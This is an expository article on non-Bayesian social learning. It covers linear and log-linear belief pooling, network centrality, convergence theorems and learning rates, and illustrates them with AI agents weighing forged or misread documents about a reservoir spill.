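# Non-Bayesian social learning under misleading signals, and what its convergence results guarantee for networks of AI agents

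## Signals, beliefs and networks: the terms of the problem

Non-Bayesian social learning is a field of economics and engineering that studies how a group of agents forms an opinion when each agent has its own stream of evidence and hears the opinions of some of the others. The agents can be people, sensors or computer programs. They use Bayes' rule to update on their own evidence but average the opinions they hear, a shortcut that gives the field its name. A fully Bayesian agent would have to work out which part of a neighbour's opinion is new, which part came from a third agent, and which part it supplied itself a round earlier. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, judged that burden prohibitive even in fairly simple networks.

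Suppose several AI agents are investigating whether a chemical spill reached a town's reservoir. One reads the water company's laboratory logs, another reads hospital records, and a third reads the local press. In each round, every agent opens one new document from its own archive, revises its probability that the spill reached the reservoir, and sends that probability to some of the others. The spill did reach the reservoir, but some of the documents were forged to indicate that it didn't.

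Researchers have built systems close to this one. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give each retrieved document to a separate language-model agent. The agents debate over several rounds, and an aggregator summarizes each round for them. Each of the 500 test questions comes with an average of 5.53 documents, of which 1.70 are irrelevant or false. The false ones are real web passages in which the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues (2026) have agents exchange only probabilities for 15 rounds to identify a film from descriptive tags. In one of their two experiments, a few of the tags belong to the wrong film.

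### One agent and its documents

The *state* is what the agents are trying to learn, the one true answer among a finite set of possibilities. Here the possibilities are "reached" and "did not reach". A *signal* is the private evidence one agent receives in one round, in this case a document. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each document either reports contamination or denies it.

To learn from a document, an agent needs a *likelihood model*, its account of how probable each signal is under each state. For example, the agent with the laboratory logs expects 80 percent of them to report contamination if the spill reached the reservoir, and 40 percent if it did not, since laboratories raise false alarms. The agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each state, which starts at 0.5 for both.

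A report of contamination is twice as probable under "reached" as under "did not reach" (0.8 against 0.4), so by Bayes' rule it doubles the odds, and the belief in "reached" rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A denial is a third as probable (0.2 against 0.6), so it divides the odds by three, and the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. The *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the two states' probabilities, are 0 when the belief is 0.5; a report adds 0.693 and a denial subtracts 1.099. Positive log-odds mean the agent favours the true state over the false one.

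Whether this agent gets anywhere in the long run depends on what a typical document does to it. Its *average evidence* is the expected change in its log-odds from one signal. If the logs are honest and the likelihood model is right, that comes to

0.8 × 0.693 − 0.2 × 1.099 = 0.335.

Ten documents then add about 3.35 on average, which takes a belief of 0.5 to about 0.97. For an agent that reads its evidence correctly, the average evidence is the same thing as the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

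D(true ‖ false) = sum over signals s of P(s | true) × log [ P(s | true) / P(s | false) ].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is also asymmetric. If the spill had missed the reservoir, the same logs would have moved the agent towards that answer by 0.382 per document, not 0.335. The divergence is zero if, for example, the local press reports contamination half the time whatever the facts are. An agent that reads the press can then go on forever without learning anything, and has to get its answer from other agents. Jadbabaie and colleagues call the two states *observationally equivalent* for such an agent.

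### Two ways to average opinions

After a few rounds, the laboratory agent holds a belief of 0.6 and the hospital agent a belief of 0.1. Each agent has a set of *network weights*, normally summing to one, that determine how much it counts its own belief and each neighbour's. With equal weights, the two standard rules give different results.

| | Linear pooling | Log-linear pooling |
|---|---|---|
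| Quantity averaged | probabilities | log-odds |
| Two agents, weights w₁ and w₂ | w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ | w₁ log(p₁/(1−p₁)) + w₂ log(p₂/(1−p₂)) |
| Beliefs 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.405 + 0.5 × (−2.197) = −0.896 |
| Pooled belief | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Log-linear pooling takes a weighted geometric average of the beliefs and rescales it so that the probabilities sum to one. The gap between the rules is modest here but grows when an agent is nearly certain. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the log-linear pool of 0.001 and 0.5 is about 0.03, while the linear pool is about 0.25. Lowering a belief from 0.1 to 0.001 hardly changes an arithmetic mean, but it takes a great deal of evidence to justify, and the log-linear pool reflects that evidence. If one neighbour assigns a state a probability of exactly zero, the log-linear pool for that state is also zero,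 which is why work on that rule has every agent start with a positive probability on every state.

Both rules are *unanimous* when the weights sum to one, so if all neighbours hold a belief of 0.6, the pooled belief is also 0.6. An agent that instead added two log-odds at full weight, as if they rested on separate evidence, would turn two beliefs of 0.6 into 0.69.

The 2012 paper by Jadbabaie and colleagues uses linear pooling. Its agents update on their own signal, then take a weighted arithmetic average of the result and their neighbours' previous beliefs. The literature sometimes confuses the history of this rule with that of the log-linear rule. For example, *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) credits the log-linear rule to the 2012 paper. Log-linear rules have a separate history. *Learning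 without Recall* (2015) lists examples from 2010 onwards and traces the idea to older statistical work on pooling expert opinion.

*A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2017 manuscript, published in *Econometrica* in 2018) supplied a reason to prefer the log-linear rule, which had lacked one. It shows that, with three or more states, only log-linear pooling meets four conditions: the agent uses only its neighbours' latest beliefs; the labels of the states make no difference; the agent grows more confident of a state when a neighbour does; and the pooled odds between any two states depend only on the neighbours' odds between those two. If the last condition is replaced by the requirement that the pooled probability of a state depend only on the neighbours' probabilities for that state, the rule has to be linear.

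Adding a third state shows why that last condition matters. Suppose the pollution could come from the spill, farm runoff or sewage, and one agent holds beliefs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in these causes while the other holds 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5. If a test then rules out sewage, the pooled belief in the spill becomes 0.70. If both agents rule out sewage before pooling, the pooled belief in the spill is 0.625. Log-linear pooling gives 0.63 in either order.

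Papers also differ on whether an agent reads its new document before or after pooling beliefs with its neighbours. Suppose the laboratory agent starts at 0.6 and, in the same round, opens a report of contamination and hears 0.1 from the hospital agent, again with equal weights. Under the 2012 rule, it reads first and rises to 0.75, then averages down to 0.43. In the 2018 model, it pools first and drops to 0.29, then the document raises it to 0.45. Firsova and colleagues use the same log-linear pooling but put the reading first. The result is lower, at 0.37, because pooling then halves the weight of the new document as well as that of the earlier beliefs.

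The choice of average also affects learning speed. *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference* (2022) describes an "inept agent" effect under linear pooling, in which one highly self-confident agent with poor evidence slows every other agent in the network. Geometric averaging can reduce the effect if the others are sceptical of that agent.

### Who hears whom

A network is *strongly connected* if information can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through others, so an agent need not hear everyone. In one example from Jadbabaie and colleagues, seven agents form a ring that is strongly connected even though each hears exactly one other.

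A missing link can keep an agent from learning the truth. For example, one agent has perfect evidence, so a single signal settles the matter, but it also listens to a second agent, whose evidence is worthless and who listens to nobody. Both start with a belief of 0.5 in the false state, and the first agent gives equal weight to its own updated belief and the second agent's belief. In every round, the first agent's evidence reduces its belief in the false state to zero, and averaging with the second agent's belief raises it to 0.25. The first agent therefore ends every round at 0.25, although on its own it would have known the truth after one observation. An agent like the second one, which influences others but gives their beliefs no weight, is a *stubborn agent*.

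Some agents in a strongly connected network can still have more influence than others, and the difference can't be read directly from the weights. An agent's *centrality* is its long-run share of influence. It is the sum, over everyone who listens to the agent (itself included), of the listener's own centrality times the weight that listener gives the agent. The centralities of all agents must sum to one. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) gives a two-agent example. Agent 1 gives half its weight to itself and half to agent 2, while agent 2 gives 3/10 to agent 1 and keeps 7/10. Their centralities are 3/8 and 5/8 respectively. Agent 2 has more influence because it gives agent 1 less weight than agent 1 gives it. The formula confirms agent 1's centrality, since 1/2 × 3/8 + 3/10 × 5/8 = 3/8.

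If agents 1 and 2 started with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.1 and kept pooling without receiving more documents, they would settle on a common belief that weights their starting beliefs by these shares. That belief would be 0.29 under linear pooling and 0.23 under log-linear pooling. Mathematicians call an agent's share its Perron or eigenvector centrality.

### Four meanings of "misleading"

Some of the documents about the reservoir support the wrong conclusion. This can happen in four ways, and the convergence results guarantee something different in each.

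An honest source can mislead by chance. One laboratory log in five denies the contamination even though it happened, so three logs in a row all deny it with probability 0.008. An agent that reads three such denials lowers its belief in the contamination from 0.5 to 0.04. Its likelihood model allows for such runs, and each log still provides 0.335 of evidence for the contamination on average, so about ten more logs bring the belief back to 0.5. Molavi and colleagues are referring to this kind of signal when they describe agents who herd on "misleading signals they observe early on". The convergence theorems show when the effect of such signals disappears.

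A source can also favour the false state persistently. Suppose that a forger replaces some of the laboratory logs with denials and the agent keeps its old likelihood model. With a tenth of the logs forged, the share that reports contamination falls from 80 to 72 percent and the average evidence drops to 0.19, so the agent still moves toward the true state, but more slowly. The average evidence turns negative once the share falls below about 61 percent, which happens when the forger replaces a little under a quarter of the logs. At a share of 50 percent it is −0.20, and reading more logs moves the agent further toward the false state on average. The direction in which the agent drifts therefore depends on how many of the logs are forged, and it can drift to the false state even when most of them are genuine.

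The harm depends on the agent not knowing about the forgery. If it knew that 30 percent of the logs were forged denials, it would expect reports of contamination 56 percent of the time under the true state and 28 percent of the time under the false one. Its average evidence would then be positive again, at 0.17.

True evidence can mislead too, if the agent interprets it with a wrong likelihood model. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides imagine a population in which 70 percent of people have had a vaccine, and a community that judges the vaccine from the severe cases it sees. The community expects 5 percent of severe cases to be among the vaccinated if the vaccine works, and 80 percent if it doesn't. Suppose the vaccine actually prevents 57 percent of severe disease. Half of the severe cases will then be among the vaccinated, which is well below their share of the population and shows that the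 vaccine works. But under the community's model, these accurate case reports each lower the log-odds that the vaccine works by 0.61 on average, and the community grows certain that it is useless.

Forged evidence and misread evidence enter the mathematics in the same way. In both, the signals that actually arrive fit the agent's picture of the false state better than its picture of the true one:

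average evidence = D(actual ‖ model of the false state) − D(actual ‖ model of the true state).

When the agent interprets its signals correctly, the last term is zero and only the divergence from the previous formula remains. When the difference is negative, the agent is a *misled agent*, one that follows the rule honestly but whose evidence pushes it away from the true state. On its own, it will *mislearn*, or become certain of a false state. In a network, the outcome depends on how its evidence and centrality compare with those of the other agents.

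The last possibility is a false report from a *lying agent*, which deliberately departs from the rule or sends beliefs that it did not form by the rule. Its neighbours pool these reports directly, without interpreting them through a likelihood model. If the hospital agent announces 0.01 whatever its records show, a neighbour with a belief of 0.6 that weights the two equally falls to 0.31 under linear pooling and to 0.11 under log-linear pooling. Jadbabaie and colleagues assume truthful reports, so their result does not cover this case.

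An agent that receives only the number 0.1 cannot tell which of the four produced it. Some AI systems give agents more than the number. In the second round of *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), each language-model forecaster receives the percentages and written analyses of two others and is asked whether their reasoning is convincing. In the mathematical models of Jadbabaie and colleagues and of Molavi and colleagues, agents share their beliefs but not their signals.

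## Why every agent learns the truth when signals are read correctly

The main result of the 2012 paper by Jadbabaie and colleagues is a convergence theorem for linear pooling, their Proposition 3. Every agent's belief in the true state tends to 1, with probability one, under four conditions:

- The network is strongly connected.
- Every agent gives positive weight to its own evidence.
- At least one agent starts with a positive belief in the true state.
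- No false state is observationally equivalent to the true state for all agents at once.

"With probability one" allows exceptional sequences, such as one in which every log from a laboratory is a false denial, but their total probability is zero.

The list has only four conditions because the model itself makes further assumptions. Each agent knows its own likelihood model, so it knows how often each signal would occur under every state, including the true one. Agents report their beliefs truthfully. New signals arrive in every round forever, drawn from the same distribution each time and independently of earlier rounds. A real system can meet the four conditions and still violate these assumptions. For example, if a forger tampers with the reservoir agents' archives, the four conditions can still hold while the assumption about likelihood models fails.

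### What the conditions require

Agents can learn the true state together even if none could identify it alone. Jadbabaie and colleagues illustrate this with the ring of seven agents mentioned earlier. There are eight possible states, and each agent can tell only one false state from the truth, a different one for each agent. Agent 1 sees "heads" half the time under its false state and a quarter of the time otherwise. Agent 7 sees it 7/8 of the time under its false state and 1/64 of the time otherwise. Alone, each agent would rule out one state, leaving seven. On the ring, every agent learns the truth, although it may not know that most of the others exist.

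Learning depends, though, on what the agents can each tell from their own signals. In another example from the same paper, two agents each see a fair coin in every round. In one state the two coins always match, and in the other they never do. Anyone who saw both coins would know the state after one round. But each agent sees heads half the time in either state, so its signals never change its belief, and exchanging beliefs doesn't help. Two AI agents would be in this position if they had to find out whether two sets of accounts agree and each could read only one set.

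The condition on starting beliefs is weak because linear pooling averages beliefs, and the average of zero and a positive number is positive. One agent's small belief in the truth therefore reaches everyone after at most as many rounds as there are agents. Log-linear pooling spreads zeros instead, and these can appear later even if no agent starts with one. Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, simulate six sensors that look for a target among 64 possible positions and send one another rounded beliefs. With 12 bits per belief, the network found the target in all 500 runs. With 8 bits, any probability below about 0.002 becomes zero. In one such run, the belief in the true position fell below that threshold during the early fluctuations, and the network settled on a wrong position. An agent that reports whole percentages rounds even more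 coarsely than 8 bits does.

Molavi and Jadbabaie showed in *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning* that two of the four conditions are stricter than necessary. Only the agents whose signals jointly identify the truth have to give weight to their own evidence. The network also doesn't have to be strongly connected, as long as every group of agents that listens to nobody outside it can identify the true state from its own members' signals. A stubborn agent with uninformative signals fails this condition because it is a group of one that cannot identify the true state.

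### How the proof works

The proof tracks the sum of all agents' beliefs in the true state, weighted by each agent's centrality. Averaging beliefs doesn't change this sum, so only new evidence can.

A signal multiplies an agent's belief in the true state by the signal's probability under that state, divided by the probability the agent had forecast for it. Take the laboratory agent at a belief of 0.5. It forecasts a report of contamination with probability 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. A report multiplies its belief by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and a denial multiplies it by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If 80 percent of the logs report contamination, the expected factor is

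0.8 × 1.33 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.17,

and the agent's belief rises on average from 0.5 to 0.58.

This step requires the signals to come from the distribution the agent assumes. If they do, the expected factor is at least 1, whatever the agent currently believes. If forgeries have cut the share of reports to 50 percent, the factor at a belief of 0.5 is 0.92, and the belief falls on average. Fewer forgeries are needed to break the proof than to stop the agent from learning. With a share of 72 percent, the laboratory agent on its own would still reach the truth, but the expected factor drops slightly below 1 once its belief is above 0.8, so the proof no longer applies.

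With honest signals, the weighted sum never falls in expectation, and it cannot exceed 1. By the martingale convergence theorem, it therefore converges, so its expected gains shrink to zero. A similar argument using logarithms, which also requires honest signals, shows that no agent's belief in the truth fades to zero. Together, these results imply that every agent's forecasts of its own next signal become correct.

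An agent can forecast its next signal correctly without knowing the true state. Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011), in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, give an example in which a signal is "heads" with probability 1/3 under the true state, 1/4 under one false state and 3/5 under another. An agent that assigned 76 percent to the first false state and 24 percent to the second would forecast the next signal perfectly while giving the true state no probability. But it would forecast longer sequences incorrectly. For example, it would expect heads, tails, tails with probability 0.130, when the true figure is 0.148. An earlier version of the theorem avoided this problem by assuming that every agent has some single signal that is more probable under the truth than under any state it can distinguish from the truth. No single signal meets that condition in this example, but the sequence heads, tails, tails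 does, and Molavi and Jadbabaie prove that some finite sequence always will. Since the agents' forecasts of sequences also become correct, each agent must eventually reject every false state that its own signals can distinguish from the truth.

The last step is to show that if one agent rules out a false state, every agent does. An agent that keeps averaging in a neighbour's belief can bring its own belief in a false state to zero only if the neighbour's belief in that state also goes to zero. The same is true of the neighbour and the agents it listens to, and in a strongly connected network this chain reaches every agent.

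### The same result for log-linear pooling

Molavi and colleagues call the four conditions behind their log-linear rule imperfect recall (an agent uses only its neighbours' latest beliefs), label neutrality, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their proof that these force agents to average log-odds is short. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the pooled log-odds between two states are some function g of the neighbours' log-odds between the same two states, and by label neutrality g is the same for every pair. Now take three states: spill, farm runoff and sewage. The log-odds of spill against sewage equal those of spill against runoff plus those of runoff against sewage. This has to be true both before and after pooling, so

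g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).

The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums. Monotonicity then makes the weights positive.

Non-Bayesian learning is closer to Bayesian reasoning than its name suggests. Molavi and colleagues show that in some networks, fully Bayesian agents also combine log-odds in a weighted sum. But they use the whole history of their neighbours' reports, and may give old reports negative weight to subtract information they have already counted.

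The four conditions don't require the weights to sum to one. Theorem 4 adds this requirement by assuming a unanimous rule. Under this theorem, all agents on a strongly connected network learn the truth with probability one, provided that they can collectively distinguish the states and that the weights on neighbours, if they shrink over time, shrink more slowly than 1/t. If the weights never change, unanimity is enough (Corollary 1). The paper proves the same for linear pooling, and further theorems show how learning can fail when the rule is not unanimous or strays too far from the log-linear form. Oukaci and colleagues have since extended the result to networks in which each agent uses a different pooling rule and changes it over time, still assuming that each agent knows its own signal distributions.

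### From one round to the long-run rate

Log-linear pooling has the advantage that one can follow the whole process with addition. Let xᵢ(t) be agent i's log-odds after round t, and wᵢⱼ the weight it gives agent j. Let eᵢ(t) be the evidence in its latest signal, such as the laboratory agent's 0.693 from a report of contamination. In the 2018 model, an agent pools and then reads:

xᵢ(t+1) = sum over j of wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + eᵢ(t+1).

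Each xⱼ(t) on the right is a weighted sum of log-odds from the round before, plus a signal. Substituting repeatedly turns agent i's log-odds into a sum over every signal that anyone has read, plus a term from the starting beliefs. A signal that agent j read k rounds ago has a weight that depends on all the k-step routes from j to i. If agents keep some weight on their own previous beliefs, this weight converges to agent j's centrality as k grows, so old documents keep their influence without coming to dominate. The limit is the same for every agent i.

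To get the rate, multiply each agent's equation by its centrality cᵢ and add the equations up. On the right, xⱼ(t) now appears with the coefficient c₁w₁ⱼ + c₂w₂ⱼ + …, which by the definition of centrality is just cⱼ. Writing X(t) for the centrality-weighted sum of everyone's log-odds gives

X(t+1) = X(t) + sum over i of cᵢ eᵢ(t+1).

The pooling has dropped out. Adding up t rounds and dividing by t gives

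X(t)/t = X(0)/t + (1/t) × sum over rounds s and agents i of cᵢ eᵢ(s).

The starting beliefs contribute X(0)/t, which goes to zero. By the law of large numbers, the rest tends to

long-run rate = sum over i of cᵢ × (average evidence of agent i).

Pooling also keeps the gaps between agents' log-odds from growing in proportion to t, so each agent's log-odds grow at this same rate. Lalitha and colleagues obtain the same formula for agents that read their signals before pooling.

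The derivation needs agents to read their evidence correctly only to show that the rate is positive. If they do read it correctly, each agent's average evidence is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. At least one divergence is above zero because some agent can tell the false state from the truth, and every centrality is positive because the network is strongly connected. The rate is therefore positive, and every agent learns the truth.

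When there are several false states, the agents rule out each at its own rate, and the slowest rate determines how long they take to learn the truth. If the seven agents on the ring pool log-linearly and all give themselves the same weight, each has a centrality of 1/7. The log-odds against the false state that only agent 7 can exclude then grow by an average of 0.28 per round, compared with 0.019 for the one that only agent 1 can exclude. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 against takes about 16 rounds on average for the first state and about 250 for the second.

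Linear pooling is slower, as Lalitha and colleagues find that their rate is strictly higher than the upper bound Jadbabaie and co-authors had derived for the linear rule. Oukaci and colleagues derive an upper limit on the rate of any admissible rule from the signals alone. This limit is the rate of an imaginary agent that receives, in every round, whichever signal in the network most favours the truth.

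A higher convergence rate does not necessarily mean better decisions. Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, point out that squaring and rescaling a rule's output beliefs doubles its rate. A belief of 0.99 becomes 0.9999, but the most probable state stays the same, so no wrong decision is corrected. They prefer to measure how often an agent's favoured state is false. For two states with normally distributed signals, they compare this error probability with that of a central Bayesian observer who sees all the data. Both probabilities go to zero, but their ratio does not go to one. An agent's error probability stays higher by a factor that depends on its position in the network and on the starting beliefs.

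### One informed agent among three

Suppose that only the laboratory agent has informative documents. The hospital records and the local press look the same whether or not the spill reached the reservoir. The press agent is the influential one, and it doesn't listen to the laboratory agent at all:

| Listener | Weight on laboratory | Weight on hospital | Weight on press | Listener's centrality | Average evidence |
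|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.335 |
| Hospital | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Press | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |

The network is strongly connected, since the laboratory's evidence reaches the press agent through the hospital agent. The long-run rate is 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335 per round, a tenth of the rate the laboratory agent would achieve alone.

In a harder case, the press agent starts with a belief of only 0.01 in the true state, while the others start at 0.5. If every laboratory log carried exactly the average evidence, the laboratory agent's belief would fall to 0.12 after one round and to 0.07 after three. Jadbabaie and colleagues warn of this early movement towards the most persuasive agents. The laboratory agent's belief would then recover, passing 0.5 around round 81. The press agent's would pass 0.5 around round 99, and all three would be above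 0.99 by about round 236. The laboratory agent's log-odds would stay about 0.6 ahead of the press agent's as both beliefs rose.

The bad prior has slowed the network's learning. It contributed 0.7 × (−4.6) = −3.2 to the weighted sum at the start, and this amount stays fixed while the evidence adds 0.0335 in an average round. With a prior of one in a million, the agents would need more rounds but would still learn the truth.

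An unlucky run of documents works in much the same way. Three denials in a row lower the weighted sum by 0.33. Recovering from this takes about ten average rounds, as it does for the laboratory agent alone, because the network shrinks good and bad evidence by the same factor. The low rate is therefore less alarming than it looks. If all three agents had started at 0.5, the network would eventually favour the wrong state about as often as the laboratory agent would alone, but with less confidence. Lalitha and colleagues prove more generally that, when the evidence in any one signal is bounded, the probability of falling short of the long-run rate by any fixed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

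The theorem also applies when an influential agent has no evidence. The press agent holds 70 percent of the influence and has no evidence, so it slows the others' learning but doesn't change what they eventually believe. They would learn faster if the informed agent had a better position in the network. Lalitha and colleagues simulate a grid of 25 agents in which only one is informed. The agents learn the truth whether the informed agent is in the middle or in a corner, but learning is fastest from the middle, where it has four neighbours, and slowest from a corner, where it has two.

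Influential agents can do more harm in other models of opinion formation. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, agents repeatedly average their opinions but receive no evidence after the start. Jadbabaie and colleagues contrast their result with two studies from 2010 that build on DeGroot's model. Golub and Jackson found that the consensus approaches the truth as the network grows without limit, provided that no agent is overly influential. Acemoglu and co-authors found that influential agents can spread misinformation.

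Suppose that, of the three reservoir agents, the laboratory agent opens one report of contamination and no more documents arrive for anyone. Pooling then keeps the weighted sum at −3.2 plus 0.07 for the report, and all three agents settle on a belief of about 0.04 in the true state. The press agent's opening opinion keeps its 70 percent share of the outcome because no further evidence accumulates against it. If a document arrives every round, the accumulated evidence eventually outweighs that opinion.

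Influence still determines how much each agent's new evidence counts. But when every agent reads its signals correctly, the quantities being weighted are all zero or positive, so their sum can't be negative however influence is distributed. Even if the press agent held 99 percent of the centrality and the laboratory agent held 0.1 percent, the agents would still learn the truth, although the weighted sum would take about 13,600 rounds just to return to zero.

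## What else the guarantee needs: fresh evidence, enough rounds and correct weighting

The press agent's bad start did no permanent harm because new documents kept arriving. The convergence theorems assume endless new evidence, unlimited rounds and weights that sum to one for each agent. If any of these conditions fails, a group can end up wrong or undecided even if every agent is honest and reads its documents correctly.

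### A single batch of evidence

An archive has a limited number of logs, which may be too few for the agents to learn the truth. Suppose the laboratory agent has only 50 logs, the other two agents have nothing informative, and the press agent again starts at 0.01. Fifty average logs raise the centrality-weighted sum of log-odds from −3.2 to about −1.5. Further discussion doesn't change this sum, and all three agents settle on a belief of about 0.18 in the true state. They would need about 96 average logs to reach 0.5.

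In the extreme case, each agent forms a belief from one batch of documents and afterwards only exchanges beliefs. Everyone then settles on the centrality-weighted average of the initial log-odds or, under linear pooling, of the initial probabilities. Take ten equally central agents, eight with a belief of 0.6 in the true state and two with a belief of 0.1:

| Method | Calculation | Final belief |
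|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Log-linear pooling | 0.8 × 0.405 + 0.2 × (−2.197) = −0.115 | 0.47 |
| Bayes' rule applied to all ten batches | 8 × 0.405 + 2 × (−2.197) = −1.15 | 0.24 |

Under log-linear pooling, the two doubters narrowly outweigh the other eight, because moving an agent from 0.5 to 0.1 takes 5.4 times as much evidence as moving it to 0.6. The last row shows what an observer who sees all ten batches would conclude, assuming that the batches are independent and that everyone started at 0.5. The evidence here points to the false state, as honest evidence sometimes does. In about a quarter of the cases where ten agents hold these beliefs, the state that the two doubters doubt is the true one. Agents would recover from such evidence if they had a steady supply of new documents, but they can't recover through discussion alone.

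Averaging also limits how confident a group can become. If a thousand equally central laboratory agents each start at 0.5 and read one genuine log, about 800 rise to 0.67 and about 200 fall to 0.25. Either rule then brings them all to about 0.58. A Bayesian observer who read all thousand logs would be almost certain. Adding more agents makes the group more likely to end near 0.58, but doesn't make it more confident than that.

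Large groups do better when they estimate a quantity, such as the concentration of the chemical in the water. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010), each agent's initial estimate is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. The agents then average their estimates repeatedly, as in DeGroot's model, and reach a consensus in which each initial estimate counts in proportion to the centrality of the agent who made it. Golub and Jackson prove that this consensus converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the centrality of the most influential agent shrinks to zero.

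The variance of the consensus shows why. If the initial errors are independent and all have variance v, then

variance of the consensus = v × (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²).

The sum in brackets is at least the square of the largest centrality. It is at most the largest centrality, because the centralities sum to one. The error therefore goes to zero if and only if the largest centrality does.

A group can grow without meeting this condition. Suppose that one coordinator exchanges estimates with every other agent, that the others hear only the coordinator, and that each agent gives equal weight to its own estimate and each one it hears. With n agents, the coordinator's centrality is n/(3n − 2), so more than a third of its initial error remains in the consensus however many agents join. Golub and Jackson show that when all ties are mutual and agents pay equal attention to all their neighbours, the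 condition fails only if some agent keeps a fixed share of all the links as the network grows. In other networks, a small group that everyone heeds, even indirectly, can also leave a lasting error in the consensus. They also find that how quickly the agents agree does not affect whether they are right.

The coordinator causes the same problem when agents pool beliefs about the reservoir. Let everyone in a very large network of this shape start at 0.5 and read one laboratory log. If the coordinator's log is a false denial, which happens one time in five, log-linear pooling gives

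1/3 × (−1.099) + 2/3 × 0.335 = −0.143,

a belief of 0.46. The whole group then leans the wrong way because of one document, although about 80 percent of the logs were right.

*Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) adds another obstacle, which arises when only some agents begin with a signal. The weight of each signal then depends on how many agents are closest to the one that holds it, and on how well-connected those agents are. As a result, a network that passes Golub and Jackson's test can still lose much of its information. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan (2018), in *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, describe the typical case, in which the informed agents are close together in a few communities. In their own model, agents report how confident they are as well as what they think, and the loss does not occur.

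### How many rounds it takes

The theorems describe what happens in the limit, but a group usually has to decide by some date. Suppose that every agent has a source that is right 60 percent of the time. A signal moves the agent's log-odds by 0.405 in one direction or the other, so the average evidence is

0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081.

Because the centralities sum to one, the group's long-run rate is also 0.081 per round. At that average rate, agents that start at a belief of 0.5 need about 57 rounds to reach 0.99, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.595. After 15 rounds, the length of the exchanges in the experiments by Firsova and colleagues, the agents' expected log-odds are only 1.22, which corresponds to a belief of 0.77.

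Individual runs vary widely around this average. An agent working alone needs 12 more right signals than wrong ones to be more than 99 percent confident in the true state. After 57 rounds, slightly fewer than half of such agents will have that lead, and about 6 percent will still favour the false state, down from 21 percent after 15 rounds. An agent needs roughly 160 rounds to have a 95 percent chance of being more than 99 percent confident in the true state.

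Ten such agents who weight one another equally don't become confident any sooner, because pooling averages their evidence instead of adding it up. They do become more reliable, since their unlucky runs mostly cancel out. Pooling cuts an agent's chance of favouring the false state after 57 rounds from 6 percent to a few in a million. Their beliefs are therefore far too cautious. A Bayesian observer who saw all ten sources would gain 0.81 per round and pass 99 percent after about six. When the group's shared belief is 0.8, its evidence would justify a belief above 0.99999. A user who reads that 0.8 as a one-in-five chance of error would greatly overestimate the risk, which is the safer direction in this case.

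For a guarantee with a deadline, one needs a bound that holds at a particular round. Shahrampour, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie (2014), in *Distributed Detection*, prove one for log-linear pooling with agents that pool first and then read. With equal starting beliefs in every state, the following holds for any given agent at round t with probability at least 1 − δ:

log(belief in false states) ≤ −Rt + B√(2t log(m/δ)) + (8B log n)/g + log m.

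R is the long-run rate for the false state that is hardest to exclude, m is the number of states and n is the number of agents. B limits how far the logarithm of any signal's probability can be from zero, so it is large if some signals are very rare. The first term is the steady accumulation of evidence. The second allows for bad luck and grows only with the square root of time, so the first eventually becomes larger.

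The third term accounts for the time information takes to spread. It depends on the *spectral gap* g, which is one minus the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of network weights. If all agents weight one another equally, a single round mixes their beliefs completely and g is 1. If information has to pass through many intermediaries, g is close to zero.

For ten agents with 60 percent sources and equal weights, the bound guarantees a belief of 99 percent with probability 0.95 after about 1,440 rounds. If the same agents form a ring in which each gives half its weight to itself and half to one neighbour, g falls to 0.049 and the bound rises to about 6,900 rounds. Both numbers are far above the 57 rounds of the average case because the bound covers every network and signal source with the same R, B and g. It is mainly useful for showing what slows a group down. Shahrampour and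 colleagues conclude that agents learn faster when the most central ones have the best sources, and that losing links slows learning in networks with symmetric weights.

Learning can also slow down or fail if agents give one another less and less weight over time. Molavi and colleagues work out what happens when everyone hears everyone and these weights shrink faster than 1/t, the limit in the theorems. If they shrink as 1/t^1.5, an agent with no informative signals of its own still learns the truth, but its log-odds grow only with the square root of time, so doubling them takes four times as many rounds. If they shrink faster than 1/t², such an agent can remain uncertain forever. When the two most distant agents are d steps apart, learning can fail once the weights shrink faster than 1/t^(1 + 1/d), so the limit is stricter when information has to travel further. On a ring of seven agents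 where each hears one other, d is 6 and the exponent is about 1.17.

### Counting the same evidence twice

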